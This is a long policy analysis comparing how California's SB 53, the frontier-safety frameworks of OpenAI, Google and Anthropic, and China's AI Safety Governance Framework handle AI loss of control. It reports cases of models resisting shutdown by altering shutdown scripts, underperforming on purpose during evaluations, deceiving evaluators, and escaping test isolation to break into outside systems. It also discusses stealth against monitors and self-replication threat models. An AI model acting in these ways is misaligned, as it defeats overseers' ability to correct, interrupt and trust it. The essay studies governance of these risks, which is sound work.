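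OpenAI has been accused of breaching SB 53's duty to follow one's own framework. In the framework it published in May 2026, the company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for loss of control and for three other dangers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, and that it broke the law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI did assess the models under a separate internal policy, which has no category for loss of control, and that the company is "confident" it complied. If the framework does promise published tiers, the attorney general could probably prove a breach without showing that anyone was hurt.

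Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). When Bonta sued in November, the caption of his complaint cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance (California Attorney General's Office, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*).

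### Whether the thresholds act too late

For incident reports, critics are mostly right that SB 53 catches a loss of control only after it has done serious harm, although one person's minor injury is enough to make it reportable. The reporting rules are much less sensitive to property damage. If an escaped model destroyed $900 million worth of data without hurting or deceiving anyone, its developer would have nothing to report.

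The rest of the law applies earlier. Large developers must assess catastrophic risk before they deploy a model, plan for the possibility that it will circumvent oversight, and send the state regular summaries about internal use. Ziosi describes this approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose evidence that officials can then check. The companies also choose most of that evidence, which weakens the approach. An early warning also gives the state no new power to intervene. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a national law would need to let government experts plan for an imminent catastrophe and respond to it.

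The deception clause is the best answer to the critics because it requires no injury. But it does not cover a model that escapes without deceiving its developer, and it depends on the developer's own estimate of catastrophic risk. The law may therefore leave many incidents unreported. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its November lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 required OpenAI to report an incident only if it injured someone or involved deception covered by the clause.

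In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Moses notes that the order gave agencies until 16 November to draw up recommendations on shutdown mechanisms, mandatory independent verification and wider incident reporting.

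The simplest fix would be to remove the injury requirement from the clauses on loss of control and stolen weights, and to require companies to report any event that materially raises catastrophic risk. That would bring the wording back towards SB 1047. Companies would still have to estimate the risk, so a fixed trigger, such as any unauthorised transfer of weights to an outside machine, would be easier to enforce. The Office of Emergency Services would then have to sort through many more reports, most of them about events already contained.

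## How Western companies turn the category into thresholds

The EU Code and SB 53 both leave developers to decide how much loss-of-control risk is too much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published a framework with thresholds for this risk, but the companies measure different things. OpenAI grades a model's autonomy and stealth. Google looks for the ability to get around basic oversight, and Anthropic asks whether an AI system could sabotage the organisation that relies on it. Self-replication was one of the first thresholds companies adopted, but none of the three has a threshold for it now.

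### What each company measures

OpenAI works from two documents. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is for legal compliance. It serves as the framework that SB 53 requires and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. The older *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, which can go beyond what the law requires.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model can finish multi-step tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. A Tier 2 model matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring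 can't rule out an escape from human control. Each tier combines autonomy with stealth, so a model that outperforms every expert but is poor at deception doesn't clearly fit any tier. OpenAI calls the tiers "exploratory" except where they concern AI self-improvement.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) covers loss of control in a domain called "machine learning R&D and misalignment", where misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google uses "tracked" levels for significant harm and "critical" levels for severe harm. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when, without extra safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The two critical levels concern AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical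 rate. It reaches the second when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

Anthropic has no loss-of-control category either. The nearest threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) is "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that can reach sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. In the near term, Anthropic expects this to apply mostly inside large AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The threshold therefore depends on a system's access and role as well as its abilities, so the same model could cross it in a research laboratory but not in a shop's customer-service department.

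Anthropic's second relevant threshold, for automated research, has two alternative tests. The company would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, AI itself was plausibly a substantial cause, and further acceleration seemed likely. Doubling the speed is demanding because it means fitting two years of progress into one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, the improvement in one year would have to be 81-fold (9 × 9).

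### What the companies promise to do

None of OpenAI's tiers blocks a release automatically. The company considers a model's tier, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If it is not, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has added practices outside this framework. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter research environments and more monitoring of models' reasoning. In September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. OpenAI treats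 such cases as an "aspirational north star", so they are not yet a firm commitment.

Google adds requirements as a model reaches higher levels. At the tracked level, the company periodically assesses the risk from misalignment and adds safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, if it finds the risk of internal use unacceptable. At a critical level, it must also write a safety case. An internal governance body must approve the remaining risk before Google releases the model or puts it to high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research. Google does not require this approval for further development, so staff can keep training a model that has reached a critical level.

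Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. It commits more firmly to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must set out the threats, the evidence and the safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the risks.

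The first version of Anthropic's policy went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build one, or if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. It argues that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The argument is serious, but the policy now has no unconditional stopping point for loss of control.

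### What counts as evidence

OpenAI begins with automated tests as proxies for the abilities it worries about. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. Staff then weigh further evidence, sometimes from expert testers or outside evaluators, and reach a "holistic judgment". The company treats a single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because the company could not show that it hadn't.

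Google runs "early warning evaluations" against specific threat scenarios. It can accept a model at the tracked level either because the safeguards are good enough or because the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. The second is much harder to show, because testers must establish how the model behaves in situations they have not observed.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) attempts an argument of this kind at length, building its case on misalignment from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned across all its behaviour without the company knowing. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. Anthropic concedes that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This matters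 for all three companies, because a model that can hide its behaviour well is more dangerous and harder to assess.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, July 2026 |
| Loss of control | A named category with three tiers | Part of "machine learning R&D and misalignment" | Closest match is misaligned AI in high-stakes settings |
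| Self-replication | Absent from the tiers; gaining resources is an example in Tier 3 | No threshold; security measures also guard against self-exfiltration | No threshold since 2024 |
| Deception | Ability to evade detection, which rises with each tier | Stealth, part of the tracked level | Capacity for subterfuge, part of the misalignment threshold |
| What triggers action | A judgement that the remaining risk is unacceptable | The tracked level, then two critical levels for AI research | Plausible catastrophic sabotage; automated or much faster AI research |
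| Evidence | Tests, expert judgement and a written justification | Early warning tests and a risk assessment, plus a safety case at critical levels | A Risk Report covering abilities, propensities and safeguards |
| Main promise | No deployment until the risk is acceptable | No release or high-risk internal use without internal approval | Regular Risk Reports; delays under conditions tied to competitors |

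### How self-replication lost its place

The first company frameworks treated replication as a danger in its own right. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, the abilities that METR was testing that year. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, covered replication under "model autonomy". Google's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy threshold for a model that could gain resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

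Anthropic acted first and explained its decision most fully. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect that October, made replication a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would run more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but the stricter safety standard would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted "some threshold" while it learned more about the threats, but had since concluded that replication at the levels it first considered did not justify the stricter standard. The same version added a threshold for AI research, on the grounds that rapid advances could outpace the company's ability to evaluate its models.

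OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it revised the Preparedness Framework and made autonomous replication a "research category", its label for dangers that could be severe but do not yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. AI self-improvement became a tracked category. Google has explained its changes less fully. Its change log for version 3.1 records that it merged an exploratory misalignment domain into the one for AI research, but gives no reason. Elsewhere in the framework, Google argues that AI research ability could lead to harm through misuse, misalignment or wider changes in society. This argument explains why AI research is prominent, but not why the replication threshold disappeared.

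The threat scenario has changed along with the categories. METR's 2023 scenario concerned a model already outside its developer's control. In May 2025 Anthropic noted that its threat models for advanced AI research generally involved "autonomous internal sabotage" rather than depending on stolen weights. A model sabotaging its developer from within does not need to escape or copy itself, because the company already runs many copies and gives them access to its systems.

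After this change, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic frameworks give more weight to a model's ability to hide a copy of itself than to its ability to make one. The model imagined in the discussion of the EU Code could sometimes copy itself when staff gave it the files and a server. That result alone would not place it in any OpenAI tier or cross a threshold at Google or Anthropic. If the model reliably hid the copy from several kinds of monitor in a second test, that would be evidence for placing it in OpenAI's Tier 2 and at Google's tracked level. It would also undercut Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert capabilities.

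This order of priority seems reasonable inside a company that can delete any copy it finds, but less convincing once a model can support itself on machines nobody is watching. Anthropic's stated reason for the downgrade applied only to replication "at the levels we initially considered", and models have become far more capable since 2024.

### Legal terms and narrower measurements

OpenAI's definition of loss of control combines, almost word for word, the EU Code's definition with SB 53's clause on evading control. It also includes the autonomous crimes that SB 53 treats as a separate kind of catastrophic risk.

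The tiers describe the model's capabilities, so they measure less than the EU definition, which concerns what people are able to do. If a company couldn't shut down a mediocre, honest model because customers depended on it, the model would still be in Tier 1. OpenAI also shortens the Code's list of eight sources, keeping misalignment, deception and self-improvement but leaving out self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to goal modification. A signatory must still consider all of these under the Code, but an outsider can't tell from the tiers how OpenAI would grade them.

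Google's framework follows much the same assessment cycle as the EU Code but does not adopt loss of control as a category. The term does appear in the company's research. In *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, researchers at Google DeepMind warn that scheming, in which a model knowingly and deceptively pursues an aim its developer does not share, could pose a severe risk of loss of control. They test for two reasoning abilities that they consider prerequisites for scheming. A model that fails the tests is very likely unable to scheme successfully, which is useful evidence about one route to loss of control. The tests provide little evidence about accidents or about agents that cause havoc openly.

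Anthropic keeps the legal definitions out of its policy and deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance document. In the policy, "catastrophic risk" means harm on the scale of an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems. An incident that killed 60 people could count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall far short of Anthropic's definition.

### Whether companies can judge their own thresholds

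Each company writes its own thresholds, tests its models against them and judges the results, even though it may lose a product launch if the result is unfavourable. The judgements are also getting harder. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It reworded the threshold in April and again in July. The July version excludes cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, but the change also made the threshold harder to reach. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the February rewrite broke promises many people had relied on.

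Honest mistakes are as much of a problem as self-interest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without OpenAI's new monitoring because the company had underestimated the model's abilities. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI has since made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. In the same announcement, the company said that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the old thresholds in September, when its *Path to Astra* gave a model the framework's highest cybersecurity rating for the first time.

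The companies' best reply is that nobody else has the necessary information, because only the developer can see its unreleased models, its internal logs and how much of its research AI already does. Google similarly argues that outsiders are unlikely to put more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of what its models can do. But that is a reason to give outsiders access. Anthropic partly agrees, writing that the best long-term arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate.

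Some companies already give outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing.

The most informative case so far is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.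 Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, in a document dated one day before the announcement, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the company's direction.

METR's review shows that outsiders with enough access can publicly disagree with a company. However, they cannot delay a release, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic itself has judged to be over the research threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, can also request one.

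## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The Chinese standards committee TC260 included self-replication in the first version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, a month before Anthropic downgraded the same risk from a threshold to a checkpoint. TC260 has published a new version every September since. In version 1.0, the danger is a future AI that copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to take control from people. Version 3.0, published on 14 September 2026, pays more attention to models that break rules to finish a task, and cites reports that some have already done so. The framework has never been binding, so its importance depends on how Chinese regulators and standards bodies use it.

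### Who writes it and what force it has

National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. It produces the framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator and its most powerful regulator of AI. In their Carnegie Endowment for International Peace analysis, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer note that the acknowledgements in version 2.0 include government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. China's computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the drafting of that version. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, according to the official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*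 (2026). The CAC's technical staff therefore help write guidance that the CAC may later apply.

The CAC described version 2.0 as a "technical document" of the committee, in an announcement translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The newsletter calls version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" and "not a new hard law". Version 3.0 has the same status. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that it is not mandatory but "serves as a benchmark", as excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). In the Chinese broadcast, reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen's word is 标尺, a measuring stick. Regulators can use the framework to assess the conduct of companies they supervise,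 and a company that meets it may gain its customers' trust.

A benchmark of this kind can still put pressure on a company. An official inspecting a new agent could ask why its developer has no way to interrupt it, and cite the framework as a sign of what the regulator expects. But the official could not fine the developer for breaching the framework itself. Unlike the EU Code, China's framework has no signatories, and whether a company follows it doesn't affect the company's legal protection.

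The framework also covers a much wider range of companies and people than the European and Californian rules do. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has separate guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors and the general public, and it does not single out frontier models. It did propose registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had "reached a certain threshold", but it gave no figure for that threshold, whereas the EU and California have each set one.

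### Version 1.0: a future rival for control

Version 1.0 divides AI risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. Loss of control is in the second group, as the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. Its heading in the committee's English translation is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The single sentence beneath describes an AI that acquires external resources on its own, replicates itself (自我复制), becomes self-aware, seeks external power and attempts "to seize control from humans".

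The English text states that "there is a risk" of all this. The Chinese seems more guarded, since The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) translates it as a possibility that "could not be ruled out". Someone reading only the English could easily overestimate how likely the drafters thought the scenario was.

Version 1.0 includes three of the six elements of a threat model: an actor (a future AI), some steps and an outcome. It has no trigger or warning sign, and does not explain how one step leads to another. Self-awareness is a particularly hard step to detect. Researchers can test whether a model recognises an evaluation, which is part of what the EU Code calls "self-reasoning", but they have no agreed test for whether a machine has become self-aware, so a developer would not know what to look for at that step.

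Version 1.0 has nothing about a model that deceives the people checking it. The IDAIS statement, signed in Beijing six months earlier, had made deception one of its five red lines, along with replication and power seeking, and version 1.0 has close equivalents of the other two. The omission matters because an AI that hides its acquisition of resources gives its operators less time to react.

The countermeasures barely address the scenario. In 2024, TC260 recommended two measures for ethical risks. The first was to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The second was to equip AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety with efficient emergency controls. Such controls could help people stop a malfunctioning system in a power station, but they would do little about an AI that had copied itself to rented servers elsewhere, and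 the recommendation does not apply to a model in a developer's laboratory. The registration proposal might have identified the most capable systems, but the general safety protections attached to it mention neither replication nor power seeking.

The phrase "loss of control" also appears in version 1.0 with a more ordinary meaning. A passage on finance, energy, transport and similar sectors lists it with degraded performance and interruptions as something that "improper use or external attacks" might cause. An example would be a traffic system that stops responding after a cyberattack, which doesn't require a self-aware machine. Chinese texts continue to use the term in both senses, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese literature.

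Version 1.0 seems to borrow several terms from international discussion of AI risk without the tests or duties that would give them practical effect. But it cites no source for the scenario, and similar wording does not prove that the drafters took it from the IDAIS statement or from METR.

### Version 2.0: a trigger and an off switch

TC260 released version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. It describes a scenario in which a future AI undergoes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power. If abilities grow steadily, a developer can test each new model and tighten safeguards as results worsen. But a sudden leap could make earlier test results useless, so the developer would need safeguards in place before any test showed they were necessary.

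The committee also added a fifth governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and referred to the possibility of "AI breaking loose". Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes. Sheehan and Singer caution that such commentaries are an imperfect guide to how officials will apply the framework, but they show that influential Chinese specialists took the passage seriously.

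Version 2.0 also adds an appendix on trustworthy AI, which puts human control first and calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". For "extreme situations", the committee suggests "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes wrong. Geopolitechs lists more than 30 further measures covering each stage of a system's life, including a way for developers to return to an earlier version.

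Gruetzemacher's distinction between accidental and adversarial loss of control suggests that a circuit breaker would stop a malfunctioning trading agent on a company's own servers, but not copies the agent had already made on outside machines. Version 2.0's scenario includes self-replication, so an off switch controlled by the operator can't fully address it. People would also need to detect the copying early, prevent the agent from reaching outside machines, or get help from the owners of those machines.

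Open-weight models make the problem worse. Chinese developers have released many of them, and Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of their risks. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't shut down every copy. To address defects in such models, the committee called for stronger assessment of how those defects spread to other systems, a response Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. They are right, at least for loss of control, because knowing that a flaw has spread doesn't enable anyone to shut down the models that have it.

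Version 2.0 uses "loss of control" in yet another sense when it warns of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" concerning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The concern here is extremists and terrorists using AI that works as they intend, which the EU Code treats as a risk separate from loss of control. Counting how often each framework mentions loss of control would therefore be misleading.

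### Version 3.0: misbehaviour that has already happened

TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) as a single document in Chinese and English. The preface describes the move from AI that answers questions to AI that carries out tasks. It warns that AI already shows a "self-accelerating trend" (自加速态势), in which models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves (自我递归提升). The committee calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this development will exceed human foresight and control. The preface thus treats recursive self-improvement as already under way, but leaves open whether it will lead to loss of control. Unlike the sudden leap described in version 2.0, an accelerating trend gives people something to measure.

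The principle of preventing loss of control remains and now refers specifically to the behaviour of agents (智能体行为失控). TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. It also calls for timely action on risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), whereas the corresponding principle in version 1.0 mentioned only national security, the public interest and the rights of individuals.

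The most important change is in the list of risks inherent in models, where TC260 has an item called "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). It covers models that do the following to complete a task or achieve a goal:

- obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation (不经授权自主获取系统权限和外部资源)
- bypass safety protections (绕过安全防护)
- actively deceive evaluators (主动欺骗评测人员)
- hide their true abilities (隐藏真实能力)
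- refuse users' instructions (拒绝用户指令)

The newer version lists these risks alongside familiar defects such as hallucination and weak safety training. Version 1.0 included nothing like them among its inherent risks. It described a machine taking resources because it was becoming a rival to humans, whereas the newer version describes a model that may take resources because the rules obstruct its task. For example, an agent told to raise its test score might find that the quickest method is to break into the computer that stores the answers. This behaviour doesn't require self-awareness or a wish for power, and developers can look for it in current models.

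A box beside the item describes three kinds of reported case. Some models refused a user's instruction to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or disguised what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In the third kind, models trying to improve their test scores escaped isolation and broke into real external systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. TC260 attributes the cases to industry reports and gives no names, dates or frequencies. It concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt a model and to trust its test results.

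The box doesn't show how common these behaviours are. It mixes conduct that researchers provoked in experiments with an attack on a real company, and a shutdown test designed to tempt a model reveals little about how often the model would resist in ordinary use. 郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary on how China and the United States might cooperate against loss of control, distinguishes between observed facts, judgements about risk and policy choices. A model breaking out of a test is an observed fact. Whether it would do so again in ordinary use, and with how much damage, is a judgement about risk, and whether to restrict research is a policy choice. The box establishes some facts but provides little help with judging risk or choosing policy.

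Such cases also involve Chinese models. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that Reuters examined more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, replicated or tested their boundaries. Most were controlled experiments. Reuters found no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown, though one expert it interviewed said that Chinese incidents might not become public.

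Version 3.0 also has an item on autonomous cyberattacks, which describes an agent that oversteps the rules while pursuing a legitimate task, forms its own intention to attack and carries the attack out. TC260 adds that in severe cases this could cause widespread cybersecurity incidents without warning. SB 53 covers something similar, but only if the attack could foreseeably exceed the law's thresholds for casualties or damage. The Chinese text sets no such threshold and imposes no duty that would depend on one.

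The table compares the main scenario in each version. For version 3.0, it covers the item on model behaviour and its box, as well as the principle on preventing loss of control.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What acts | A future AI | A future AI | Current models and agents |
| Trigger | None | A sudden leap in intelligence | An assigned task or goal that the rules obstruct |
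| Steps | Acquires resources, replicates, becomes self-aware, seeks power | Acquires resources, replicates, seeks power | Takes permissions and resources, bypasses protections, deceives evaluators, hides abilities, refuses instructions |
| Harm | AI tries to seize control from people | People lose control, with a possible threat to human survival | Safety limits fail, people can't intervene, and the model abuses its permissions |
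| Response | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, circuit breakers, one-click control | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response |

### What became of self-replication

Version 3.0 does not include self-replication among the behaviours in its item on models or in the accompanying box, although researchers at Fudan University had by then published two papers reporting that AI systems could copy themselves. The closest behaviour in the item is obtaining external resources without permission. An agent could use those resources to run a copy of itself, but it could also use them to gain more computing power or data.

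The section on agents does not mention copying either. It groups agents' risks under identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. Most of the examples would be familiar to a security engineer, such as stolen credentials, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. In many of them, an outside attacker takes over an agent that has no part in planning the harm. If someone stole an agent's login and used it to start 50 copies, the event would count as a failure of access control under this section.

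The older scenario, in which a future AI copies itself and competes with people, is absent from the list of defects in current models, but this does not show whether TC260 still considers it a danger. The scenario would belong in version 3.0's third group of risks, derivative risks (衍生安全风险), which covers AI's effects on society, ethics and the environment. The introduction to the risk categories places the possibility that AI will escape human control (脱离人类控制) in that group.

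The resulting division is sensible. It places misbehaviour that testers have already seen among model defects, where developers can act on it, and the larger catastrophe among the technology's long-term consequences. But the first can turn into the second. An agent that takes extra server time to finish a job might keep a spare copy of itself on the server in case of interruption, and the copy might keep running after the job is over. This would be a small version of the older scenario, even though the agent's only goal was to complete its task.

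The framework's system for grading risks has a related weakness. Version 3.0 grades them mainly by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and matches the response to the grade. Two of these three factors describe how people use a system, so a highly capable model still in its developer's laboratory, with no customers or application, could receive a high grade only for its level of intelligence. Yet one of the box's three kinds of case, the break-in from a test environment, happened before anyone had released the model. The EU Code deals with this stage more directly by requiring signatories to assess risks during development.

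### What binds Chinese developers, and what may soon

China has binding rules for AI, but they concentrate on other dangers. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services require public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator, which are the main checks before release. Sheehan and Singer write that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on employment as secondary concerns. Testing whether a chatbot will produce forbidden political material or reveal someone's personal data provides no evidence about whether an agent would resist being shut down.

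The rules closest to the subject are the guidelines on agents that the CAC and other authorities issued jointly in May 2026. According to The Straits Times, they require developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The newspaper mentions no fine for ignoring the guidelines, and guidelines normally rank below regulations in China, so these are probably official instructions that companies have good reason to follow, but without penalties of their own.

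The word "operational" seems to narrow the term "loss of control". The other items on the list are all ordinary faults and attacks, which suggests that the term refers to an agent misbehaving while it runs rather than a machine competing with humanity. The duties would help in either case, because a company that can detect an agent copying files without permission, block it and restore the system has also dealt with the first stage of the more extreme scenario. The guidelines seem to lack a test, so a developer could say that its ability to intervene had improved without showing how an agent behaves when someone tries to stop it.

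The framework is usually turned into enforceable requirements through standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some of the planned standards on labelling AI-generated content had taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for classifying and grading AI risks. In January 2026, its secretariat released a draft practice guide on the security of AI applications for public comment. Such guides advise on applying standards and do not themselves bind companies. The CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre helped draft both this guide and version 3.0. Companies including Alibaba Cloud and Huawei also helped draft the guide.

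In July 2026, a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology began recruiting companies and experts to build a separate benchmark for generative AI (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark is meant to cover six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Loss of control is not one of them, though testers could perhaps include some questions about it under value alignment or trustworthiness. The stated targets are hallucinations, data leaks and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. In a jailbreak, a person tries to misuse the model, which is nearly the opposite of a model evading the person in charge.

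| Instrument | Legal force | Does it test for loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023) | Binding | No, mainly content and data |
| Standards on labelling AI-generated content | In effect | No, they help people recognise AI content |
| Joint guidelines on agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines, with no known penalty of their own | They name it and ask for the ability to intervene, but no specific test is known |
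| Standard for classifying and grading risks | TC260 sought drafters in September 2025 | Possibly, through a system's level of intelligence |
| Practice guide on AI application security | Draft guidance, January 2026 | Mainly the security of applications |
| Industry ministry's benchmark | Under construction from July 2026 | Not among its six dimensions |

Consider again the model from the discussion of the EU Code, which made a working copy of itself in 6 of 20 attempts. Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to release it as a public assistant. The company tests it for prohibited content, checks how it handles personal data, completes its filing and labels its output. It also adds a stop button, as the agent guidelines would encourage. If the assistant passes these checks, the company may never have to tell anyone about the six copies. Officials could cite version 3.0 and ask for an explanation,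 but only if they knew about the copies. In contrast, an EU signatory would have to include loss of control in its assessment and send the AI Office a report.

Chinese officials acknowledge that testing is incomplete. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre said when version 3.0 came out that China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Of these three, only guardrail strength bears directly on a model that tries to get around its limits. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes an assessment system that combines companies' own tests with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. This could make loss-of-control testing more credible than company self-assessment alone, provided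 that the system includes such tests.

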